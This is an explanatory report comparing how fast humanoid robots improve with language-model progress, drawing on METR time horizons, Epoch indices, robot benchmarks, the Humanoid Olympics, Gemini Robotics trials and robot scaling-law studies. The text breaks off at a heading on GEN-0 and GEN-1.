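# Do humanoid robots improve as fast as language models? Data, hardware and the prospect of a sudden breakthrough

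## Background: how language models improved, and how robots learn

A humanoid robot has two arms and a roughly human upper body, usually on two legs and sometimes on wheels. For decades engineers programmed robots largely one motion at a time. Many companies now control them with large neural networks, trained in much the same way as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. This is one reason many people expect robots to improve at a similar pace.

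A robot has to learn two rather different skills, locomotion and manipulation. Locomotion is moving its own body, as in walking, running or balancing. Manipulation is moving, gripping, assembling or otherwise changing objects by touching them. Most of the work that people would pay a robot to do is manipulation.

### Exponentials, power laws and S-curves

People who say that AI is "on a curve" may mean any of three shapes. One is exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant factor in each equal stretch of time: q(t) = q₀ · 2^(t/d), where q₀ is the starting amount and d the doubling time. It appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Time is the formula's only variable, so it leaves out whatever causes the growth.

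Researchers usually relate an AI model's error to its training inputs with a power law, E = a · N^(−b), where E is the error, N is the amount of data or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. They call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law, and some have begun to fit them to robots. Returns diminish steeply. If b = 0.1, for example, doubling the data removes only about 7 percent of the error, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data.

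How fast the error falls over time depends on how fast developers raise N. If they quadruple it every year, N grows 1,024-fold in five years, so the error halves every five years for as long as the quadrupling continues. The error then declines exponentially despite the diminishing returns to N. If they instead add an amount equal to the original N every year, the first halving takes 1,023 years.

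Language-model developers have multiplied the computing power they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of findings on AI trends, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Growth this fast can continue only as long as someone can pay for each larger increase.

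An S-curve starts out like an exponential, then slows and flattens as it nears a ceiling. A success rate, the share of attempts at a task that a system completes, has to flatten eventually because it cannot pass 100 percent. Scores on individual AI tests follow this pattern, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that AI systems are reaching the ceiling on these tests faster and faster.

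The early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. Kwa and most of the co-authors work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and METR fits an exponential to its own data partly for this reason. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that growth has shown no sign of slowing, and that fitting an S-curve to its left side alone gives very different ceilings after small changes in the data. That is a fair reason to leave a ceiling out of the fit, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

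### The trend in language models

METR's measure is the time horizon: the length, in human working time, of the tasks an AI system completes half the time. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software, from picking out a shell script in a list of file names (three seconds) to speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-chip code (eight hours). They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and recorded how long the successful attempts took. Then they ran each AI model about eight times per task and fitted the formula

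p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks lengthen, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon. It describes how hard the tasks are. It does not describe how long the AI works, which is usually much less.

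GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Across the models in between, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, or seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that when METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, the long-run figure barely changed, but the recent trend was steeper. The last column below converts each doubling time into annual growth.

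| Models counted | Doubling time (METR) | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold |

By May 2026 the strongest models had become too capable for the test, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 with a new suite that includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, in line with the since-2023 figure. It also reports that exponential improvement continues on tasks a computer can check.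 The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times throughout the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are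 tenfold gains.

Epoch AI's measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, looks quite different from METR's. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score rises in a straight line. By Epoch AI's fit, it has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Models without that ability had gained 6 points a year. Extended past its last data point, the line reaches 166 in late September 2026, which matches the score Lee reports for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch changed how it calculates the index on November 4, so later scores should not be plotted on the same line.

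So the same models improve linearly on Epoch's index and exponentially on time horizon. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if time horizon measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, about ten weeks apart, would be a bigger advance than everything that came before Opus 4.5. On Epoch's index the same step is five points.

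Steady gains in reliability can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish. Suppose a task takes n steps and a model fails at each step with probability E. It finishes the task with probability (1 − E)^n, which falls to one half at about n = 0.69/E. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the model can finish half the time, and if the error rate halves at regular intervals, that length grows exponentially. The calculation ignores the fact that real models also recover from mistakes. When Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts, they found that a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31, and the later model o1 had done so in 2 of 32.

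More compute explains only part of the improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight candidate curves on four measures of progress. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the older kind. For time horizons, the lines are fitted to the logarithm, so a straight line still means exponential growth. Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

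Work inside companies is messier than a benchmark. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from Epoch's index with those that OpenAI and Google had measured internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own office, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of its index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Language models have improved extremely fast, and fastest on work that is easy to check, which a robot's work seldom is.

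### What a robot consists of

A robot's body is a chain of rigid parts connected by joints. Each joint has an actuator, which combines the motor, gearing and electronics that move it. Cameras in the head, and often on the wrists, capture the scene. Encoders measure the angle of every joint, and a legged robot also needs a motion sensor to keep its balance. Some hands have force or touch sensors, but many have neither.

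A robot's software usually has layers that run at different speeds. The lowest layer, a motor controller, compares each joint's actual angle with its target angle and adjusts the motor current to correct the difference, typically several hundred to a thousand times a second. Legged robots have another controller for balance, which companies generally train by trial and error in simulation.

The top layer of the control system is a vision-language-action model, which resembles a language model. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" and outputs movements. It may have billions of parameters, so it runs only a few times to a few dozen times a second, which is too slow to catch a slipping glass. Designers get around this by having the model output perhaps a second's worth of movements at once for the fast controller to carry out. Some split the network into a large,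 slow part that interprets the scene and a small, fast part that produces the motion.

### Where the training examples come from

A vision-language-action model is one type of robot foundation model, a neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular robots and tasks. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers often start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, then train it on recordings of many robots doing many things. In the next stage, called fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples of one task.

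Most of the robot recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, either to do the work or to record training examples. In China, a reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI watched men in virtual reality headsets steer humanoids through opening fridges, sweeping up trash and moving pillows. Other companies record without a robot. Some pay people to do chores in gloves or exoskeletons that force them to move like a robot, and others film people doing chores without such equipment. A startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, with cameras mounted on the cleaners' caps, and planned to sell the footage to robotics companies.

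Training on these recordings works much like training a language model. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and a robot model learns to predict the operator's next movement from what the cameras showed at that moment. But text had accumulated on the internet for decades before anyone trained a model on it, whereas people have to make robot recordings specifically for training. According to Understanding AI, the largest openly available set of recordings of robots performing tasks holds 3,500 hours, less than two years of one person's full-time work.

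Robots at work could record data that would speed up their improvement. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, called collecting data this way a "chicken-and-egg problem" because a robot must already be useful before anyone will deploy it, and making it useful probably takes a lot of data.

### Folding a towel

Suppose a laboratory wants a robot to fold towels. An operator drops a towel on a table and uses a pair of hand controllers to fold it with the robot's arms, which takes about a minute. The computer stores the camera images, the joint angles and the operator's commands many times a second, along with the instruction "fold the towel." The operator then crumples the towel and starts again. Two hundred folds, with several towels and different starting heaps, make a little over three hours of recording. Someone then removes the failed attempts.

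The engineers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the remaining data until its predicted movements come close to the operator's. After that, the robot works alone. It photographs the table, the model outputs a second or so of movement, the arms carry out some or all of it, and the cycle repeats until the towel is folded or a person stops the attempt. The model generates each burst of movement from what the cameras show, rather than replaying a stored towel-folding routine.

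This is also how attempts go wrong. For example, a gripper might pick up two layers of cloth when the operator always picked up one. The next image then resembles nothing in the recordings, so the next prediction is worse, and the errors accumulate. A common remedy is for the operator to take over at that point, record the recovery and add it to the training set.

To report a result, the laboratory counts successes over, say, 20 attempts. It may also try a towel of another size, or another table, to test transfer, the ability to do a task with objects, places or goals that were not in the training data. Each attempt takes a minute of real time, and somebody has to crumple the towel again and judge the fold. A language model, by contrast, can attempt a programming problem thousands of times in parallel while a program marks the answers.

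### Humanoids and arms on tables

In many laboratories, the robot handling that towel would be a pair of arms mounted on a table, each with a simple two-fingered gripper, rather than a humanoid. Other robots that manipulate objects include the large programmed arms in car factories and single arms on wheeled bases. A humanoid has a different body from these robots but may run the same kind of model.

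Researchers prefer table arms because they cost far less than a humanoid, plug into the wall and cannot fall over. Cameras on a fixed stand record the same scene every day, so a laboratory can compare this week's model with last week's, and laboratories that own the same arms can pool their recordings. The operator controls only two arms and doesn't have to control a humanoid's legs, waist and neck as well.

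Much of the published evidence about robot manipulation therefore comes from machines that never have to balance. When a humanoid reaches for a towel, its weight shifts and its cameras move with its head. It may also have hands with a dozen or more joints instead of grippers. A success rate measured on arms mounted on tables is probably closer to a humanoid's best result with the same model than to its typical result.

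## What the available measures of robot progress show

The simplest way to compare robots with language models would be to plot them on one chart, but that requires a measure that suits both. METR has come closest, with a version of its time-horizon measure that covers a self-driving system but no humanoid.

### METR's comparison across domains

The original time horizon is based almost entirely on software tasks, which left open whether AI improves as fast at other things. In July 2025 METR published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which applies the measure to nine existing benchmarks without running new experiments. METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many AI systems and some way to estimate how long each task takes a person. Some of those estimates are rough. For one set of programming problems, METR's Thomas Kwa based the estimates on how long similar problems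 had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews.

METR could fit the same logistic curve as before when a benchmark reported results in enough detail. Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage, which is not enough to determine both the horizon h and the slope β. For these, METR set β to 0.6, roughly the average from its software tasks, and found the h at which the curve predicts the published score. When METR tested this method on its own software data, the horizons were within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25 percent.

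Software, contest mathematics and science questions all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen and mouse were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast. On one of the computer-use benchmarks, more than 75 percent of a sample of 550 failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, even though the models had planned the steps in detail. Robots have a somewhat similar problem with carrying out planned movements accurately, so it is mildly encouraging that this did not slow the trend in computer use.

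Tesla's Full Self-Driving software improved much more slowly, with a horizon that doubled about every 20 months. METR estimated this horizon differently, using the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over from the software. It converted miles into minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in the city and 60 on the highway. If disengagements come at random at a constant rate, with k minutes between them on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). The time horizon is the value of t at which that chance is one half, which is k · ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car that averaged 100 city miles between disengagements would average 200 minutes between them and have a horizon of about 139 minutes.

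Over five years, the software rate of one doubling every four months gives 15 doublings, or about 33,000-fold growth, while the driving rate of one every 20 months gives three doublings, or 8-fold growth. A system limited to one-minute tasks today would reach tasks of about 14 working weeks at the software rate and eight minutes at the driving rate. At the driving rate, 15 doublings would take 25 years. The gap depends heavily on the exact doubling time. With a doubling time of six months, the slow end of the range for software and reasoning, five years would bring about 1,000-fold growth.

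The 20-month figure for driving is uncertain. It comes from a website that combines surveys with data from two third-party apps, and drivers may turn the software on mainly where they already trust it. METR also thinks that Waymo, which runs robotaxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the numbers the calculation needs. A car is also a poor stand-in for a humanoid. Driving requires avoiding contact, while a robot that handles objects has to touch them constantly. But a car must be far more reliable than a towel-folding robot before it can run unsupervised. It is hard to tell whether these differences make the figure too high or too low, so it is better read as one example of slow progress in the physical world than as an estimate for humanoids.

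Measures of software progress may also be biased. Benchmark tasks are easy to score and train on, and METR considers it plausible that people write benchmarks for skills that are about to improve.

### Whether a robot can have a time horizon

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. METR left video understanding out of its main analysis because the length of a video barely predicted whether a model could answer questions about it. Handling objects may have the same problem. Google DeepMind tested its vision-language-action model Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, on a humanoid with five-fingered hands. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the robot succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in, although a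 person needs about as long for either.

Long work can be easy for a robot if it consists of one short task repeated. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes a robot from the company DYNA that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help, at about 60 percent of human speed and with a success rate of 99.4 percent. A person would need about 14 hours to do the same work, but the robot does not have a 14-hour time horizon in METR's sense, because each napkin is a separate task. It failed on about five napkins without affecting the others, whereas an early mistake in a long program can ruin everything built on it.

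METR's appendix lists a robot benchmark, RLBench, which is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. For 18 of the tasks, METR used the length of the demonstrations that come with them as the human times. It reports no doubling time for RLBench. METR would like to see an experiment that uses task-by-task RLBench results to check whether how long a task takes a human predicts its difficulty at all.

Researchers at Anthropic tested both kinds of AI together by putting a language model in charge of a robot. The language models handled objects far better when they worked through a robot model (a vision-language-action model) than when they controlled the robot directly. Newer language models are also better supervisors, because they more often recognize that a proposed movement will fail. Overall, the pair still does worse than the robot model alone, although the best supervisors close most of the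 gap. The strongest language models already help on tasks that the robot model cannot do alone. Progress in language models therefore benefits robots, but in these tests the skill of moving came mostly from the robot model.

### Fourteen tasks and how far robots have got with them

Without a common scale, robot progress can be assessed one task at a time, as Rivière and Denain did for Epoch AI in February 2026. They chose 14 tasks in industry, households and navigation, looked for the robot that does each one best, humanoid or not, and sorted the tasks into five stages.

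| Stage | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects precisely; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sort packages on a conveyor belt; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
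| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or scope | Transport a person inside a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Pick and place varied warehouse items; maneuver underwater |

Ten of the 14 tasks were still in the laboratory. Three of the other four mainly involve moving from one place to another. The fourth is warehouse picking, where a company can arrange the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, is a fixed arm that stows and picks items as fragile as a bag of candy, and it works in a zone closed to people. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed estimated that such systems are more than 99 percent reliable, possibly 99.9 percent.

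Humanoids were rarely the best robot for an industrial job. They did best at sorting packages. An unedited one-hour video shows a robot from the company Figure doing this with a claimed accuracy of 95 percent. It was about four times slower than an average worker.

That speed is typical. Most robots took 3 to 10 times as long as a person, and a few tasks took even longer, such as folding an inside-out T-shirt, which took about 20 times as long. Rivière and Denain do not consider speed the main obstacle, since a robot can work long hours. A robot that takes three times as long as a person but runs for 20 hours a day does nearly seven hours of human work. One that takes ten times as long does only two, which is much less attractive to a factory, though a homeowner who is out all day may not mind.

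They identified poor transfer as the obstacle. Most of the robots they looked at had learned one task in one setting, and nobody had shown that they could handle a different object or room. That is acceptable in a factory, but a home robot would need retraining whenever somebody bought new pans. Laundry and tidying were the most advanced household tasks, partly because the robotics company Physical Intelligence had shown some transfer there. One of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. Another had learned to tidy from data collected in around 104 homes, and in new homes it performed almost as well as a model trained in the test homes.

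There is also some evidence that fine-tuning a general model helps with transfer. The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned robot foundation model with single-task models in 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The foundation model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks. Rivière and Denain see this as a sign that robotics is going through the same change as language modeling did in the last decade, when fine-tuning a broadly trained model began to beat training a specialist from scratch.

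The five stages describe robots at a single point in time, so they don't show how fast robots are improving. Tasks written down before any robot could do them help measure that.

### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 chores that he demonstrated himself. He had been disappointed by the World Humanoid Robot Games, where robots compete at sports, and argued that what people really care about is robots that do their chores. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that humanoids at the August 2026 games in Beijing broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails.

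Holson thought robots were limited by how they were trained and how precisely they could move. Most learned by imitating a teleoperator, who got no force feedback, had no sense of touch, and could do little more with the robot's fingers than open and close them. He guessed from videos that the robots were accurate to within one to three centimeters. Robots could easily fold a towel within those limits, so he picked chores that he thought would exceed them.

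Each of the five events had a bronze, a silver and a gold task. The door tasks ranged from a push door with a round knob to a pull door that closes by itself. The laundry tasks began with folding an inside-out T-shirt and ended with hanging up a dress shirt that had one sleeve inside out. The tool tasks were cleaning a window, making a peanut butter sandwich and using a key. The fingertip tasks were rolling socks, using a dog-waste bag and peeling an orange by hand. The last event was wet work, such as washing a greasy pan. Each entry had to be an uncut video at normal speed, with the robot working autonomously and taking no more than ten times as long as Holson had.

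He expected the hardest tasks to remain unsolved for a year or a year and a half. The research institute IHMC Robotics won the first bronze in October by getting through the push door in 18 seconds. Then, on December 22, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported gold in three events and silver in the other two. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* put the company's total at 11 of the 15 tasks. The company missed the other two golds because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool, which the rules forbid.

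Physical Intelligence had fine-tuned its existing model on each task, using under nine hours of new data for most of them. On average the robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and got 72 percent of the way through a task. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had never been trained on robot data, which completed no tasks and averaged 9 percent progress. Nine hours of new data were enough only because the existing model had already been trained on much more robot data.

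A medal takes one good video, so a robot that fails half the time can win it. The medals show when a robot first managed a chore, but they are weak evidence of when it could do the chore reliably enough for paid work. Still, the 52 percent success rate is close to the 50 percent that METR uses to define its time horizon, which measures task length by how long a person would take. Most of these chores take a person a few seconds to a few minutes, so by this measure the best robots of late 2025 had a horizon of minutes at most, when language models had reached several hours in software. Even this comparison favors the robots, because the company trained them on each task in advance, while METR does not train models on its tasks before testing them.

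In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, his follow-up post of January 2026, Holson wrote that robots had done nearly all the tasks about a year and three months sooner than he expected. He told Scientific American that he had thought home robots were at least 15 years away but now thought they were at least six years away. He said he had underestimated how far a robot could get with cameras and a simple gripper. But he had chosen tasks that he predicted somebody would soon be able to do, which is the same selection effect that METR suspects in its benchmarks. He also doubted that the robots would do as well with a different table, different lighting or another sock, and thought each step toward generality took about ten times more data.

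Progress on the original list continued in April 2026, when the Chinese company Xingdong Era beat Physical Intelligence on three tasks, according to gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Its robot peeled an orange 35 percent faster and without tools, used the key 25 percent faster, and turned a sock inside out 30 percent faster. Holson's second set of challenges is harder. The bronze task in its egg event is to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, the first of his challenges that a slow robot cannot do at all. The silver task is to cook an egg sunny side up.

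### Google DeepMind's 2026 models

Google DeepMind has published many success rates of its own. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the model as the company's first to control an entire humanoid, where earlier ones moved only the upper body. When told to put a watering can in a bin on a bottom shelf, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid walks to the table, picks up the can, takes it to the shelves and sets it down. A separate planning model keeps track of tasks that last several minutes. Developers can also adapt a smaller version of Gemini Robotics 2 to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

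The success rates were lower than one might expect from the videos. According to humanoid.guide, the humanoid picked things up from a shelf in 76.3 percent of attempts, from a table in 68.4 percent and from the floor in 45.7 percent. With the more elaborate hands, it sealed a ziplock bag in 40 percent of attempts and tied a trash bag in 44 percent. The trash bag result is some progress since February, when Rivière and Denain had found no robot that closed one.

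Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on November 10, 2026. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than before, depending on the type of task, at speeds 20 to 30 percent higher. These are relative gains, so an increase of 100 percent could mean a rise from 40 percent to 80 or from 10 to 20. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 智东西, gives some of the underlying numbers. The success rate rose from 29 percent to 75 for taking a mug off a hook and putting it on a table, from 0 to 93 for closing a toolbox lid, and from 0 to 52 for sweeping trash into a dustpan with a brush.

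The company also tested the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 humanoids there picked loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with a 96 percent success rate. This is the best result here for a humanoid doing paid work in its actual setting, but it is still below the 99 percent that Rivière and Denain required for warehouse picking.

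Google presents the trial as a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was moving. The number of attempts matters because, with 24 successes in 25, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 80 to 99 percent, while 960 in 1,000 would narrow the range to between 95 and 97. The definition of success matters too. If 96 percent is the rate for single brackets, a container that needs ten of them comes out right only about two times in three.

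Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training improved the model's performance considerably, and that performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). This is a kind of transfer from a practice setup to a factory, although the job stayed the same.

### Why demonstrations mislead

The public sees robots mostly in videos, and companies decide what goes into them. Editing hides the failed attempts. Figure's hour of package sorting stood out because most demonstrations are short clips with many cuts. Some companies also speed up their footage, and videos of robots tidying bedrooms often run at up to ten times normal speed. When the company Skild showed a robot putting earphones into their case, the video's speed varied, and Rivière and Denain could only estimate that the robot was at least three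 times slower than a person.

Viewers of a demonstration may also not know whether a person is controlling the robot. 1X, which sells a home humanoid named Neo for $20,000, has shown it watering plants, but the robot does not appear to have been acting autonomously. Real deployments can also rely on teleoperation. Loki Robotics ran its cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, and it acknowledged that operators had to step in remotely for many of the unusual cases. A company's report of months of operation omits the most important figure if it doesn't give the share of time the robots were under human control.

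Rehearsed settings are harder to spot, because nothing in the video is false. Physical Intelligence's robot does open a lock with a key, but Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those particular locks. A robot at Berkeley that assembles an IKEA shelf handles only one type of plank, a person drives all the screws, and the last plank has special handles for the robot to hold. In Zippy's cooking demonstrations, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients.

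### Shared tests and their ceilings

Laboratories could settle many of these doubts by running the same test, as language-model developers do. This is expensive for robots because an evaluation needs either large-scale simulation or real machines, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains.

Without a shared test, even one company's results can be hard to compare. In July, Google DeepMind reported a 32 percent success rate for Gemini Robotics 2 on a dustpan task. In November, it reported a 52 percent success rate for a new model at sweeping trash into a dustpan, up from 0 percent. The hands, brush or mess probably differed between the tests, so an outsider cannot tell whether the improvement over four months was 20 or 52 percentage points.

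RoboArena is an attempt at a common test on real robots. Developers submit a model, volunteers compare two models at a time on tasks they choose, and the results determine each model's Elo rating, a score also used to rank chess players. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends this format because it needs fewer expensive trials than testing every model on every task. However, Elo ratings only rank models against each other, so they cannot go on a chart next to time horizons. A model could rise in the ranking while all the models still dropped most of what they picked up. Some teams also volunteered as evaluators and often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which could skew the ranking if the unfinished ones were those their own model was losing.

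Simulated benchmarks are cheaper than tests on real robots and anyone can run them, but the easier ones seem to be reaching their ceiling. In April 2026, *Robotics, measured honestly* (2026), from Codesota, a website that tracks benchmarks such as LIBERO and ManiSkill, described picking up and placing objects as essentially solved, while success on long tasks remained below 50 percent. One website's summary is weak evidence on its own. If it's right, progress on the easy benchmarks would appear to level off just as robots were becoming useful.

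Success rates on household tasks are much lower. Robots failed 88 percent of these tasks according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). Physical Intelligence's robots failed 48 percent of the time on similar chores. The tasks differed, as no doubt did the robots and how much they had practiced each task, so we cannot tell from these two numbers whether robots in general are improving.

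A more official set of tasks may be coming. According to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, NIST, the US standards agency, and others plan to show a range of humanoid challenges at the IEEE Humanoids conference in Santa Clara, which opens on December 6, 2026.

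## Scaling laws for robot models

A scaling law predicts how much a model will improve with twice as much data or twice the size. This makes it more useful for forecasting than a success rate, which only measures what a robot could do when it was tested. Language-model developers have used scaling laws since about 2020 to decide how large a model to train. Robot researchers have fitted their own and found that robot models also improve fairly regularly as data, model size and compute grow. But most of the robot formulas predict how closely a model imitates a person's movements, which is only loosely related to whether the robot completes its task.

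### The first evidence

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, went through 327 papers on robot models and on language models that control robots. Only 13 percent reported how results changed as data, model size or compute increased. From these, Sartor and Thompson took every series of results with at least three points and fitted each one separately with

error rate = (A/D)^b + E

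where the error rate is the share of failed attempts, D is the amount of data (usually the number of demonstrations), A is a constant, b sets how fast failures decline, and E is the error that would remain however much data the developers added. They used the same form for model size and for compute. The third column below shows how much of each resource it takes to halve the error, treating E as zero. The last column gives the exponents that OpenAI researchers found for language models in 2020.

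| Resource | Exponent b for robots (median) | Increase that halves the error | Exponent for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.217 | 24-fold | 0.095 |
| Model size | 0.172 | 56-fold | 0.076 |
| Compute | 0.105 | 736-fold | 0.050 |

Sartor and Thompson concluded that robots improve notably faster with scale than language models do. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because the exponents describe different quantities. A language model's error measures how badly it predicts the next word, and even a small reduction can make the model much more capable. For robots, the error is the failure rate, and halving it from 80 to 40 percent is normal in early research.

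The fits are also weaker evidence than their quality suggests. The power law accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the typical data series, compared with 60 percent for a straight line, but it has three adjustable constants. Such a curve can pass almost exactly through three points that show diminishing returns, and many of the series had three points or fewer. All the compute figures come from a single paper. Sartor and Thompson also set aside the 13 percent of series whose exponents fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

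Adding data reduced failures much more slowly on tasks the robot had not seen in training. On seen tasks, the average exponent for data was 0.389, so about six times as much data would halve the failures. On unseen tasks it was 0.155, so halving them would take almost 90 times as much. These averages come from 15 and 27 series, so the exact figures could easily change, but the gap is wide.

### Why more places help and more repetition does not

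*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) helps explain this gap. The team recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with a handheld gripper, which records a person's movements as they do a task with it. They then ran more than 15,000 attempts on real robots, always in places or with objects that the model had not seen. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. Testers scored each step from 0 to 3, and the robot switched between models at random to limit the testers' bias.

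Lin and colleagues varied the number of places, the number of objects and the number of demonstrations separately. With places and objects rising together from 1 to 32, the gap between the robot's score and a perfect score followed a power law. For the mouse task the fit was

gap = 1.263 · n^(−0.683)

where n is the number of different places, each with its own mouse. Every doubling of n removed about 38 percent of the gap. The exponent varied from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the task and on what they increased.

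Collecting more demonstrations in the same place helped only up to a point. With 32 places, scores stopped improving after about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. A thousand recordings of one kitchen do little to prepare a robot for another. Using this approach, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train models for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. The robot succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts at each task in eight places it had never seen.

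That is an impressive result for so little work, but raising the score further takes much more. The formula implies that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take data from 1,191 places, 37 times as many as Lin and colleagues used, though they did not test that prediction. They also trained a separate model for each task, so their law describes how well a robot performs a task it already knows in a new room, not how fast it would learn new tasks.

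In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in cluttered scenes, where the robot had to pick the right object from several similar ones. They collected 6,400 demonstrations of four tasks and found that scores flattened toward an upper limit as they added kinds of object. Their models reached around 85 percent success. Gains can therefore shrink even with a fairly small dataset, probably because something other than the amount of data is holding back performance.

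### GEN-0 and GEN-1

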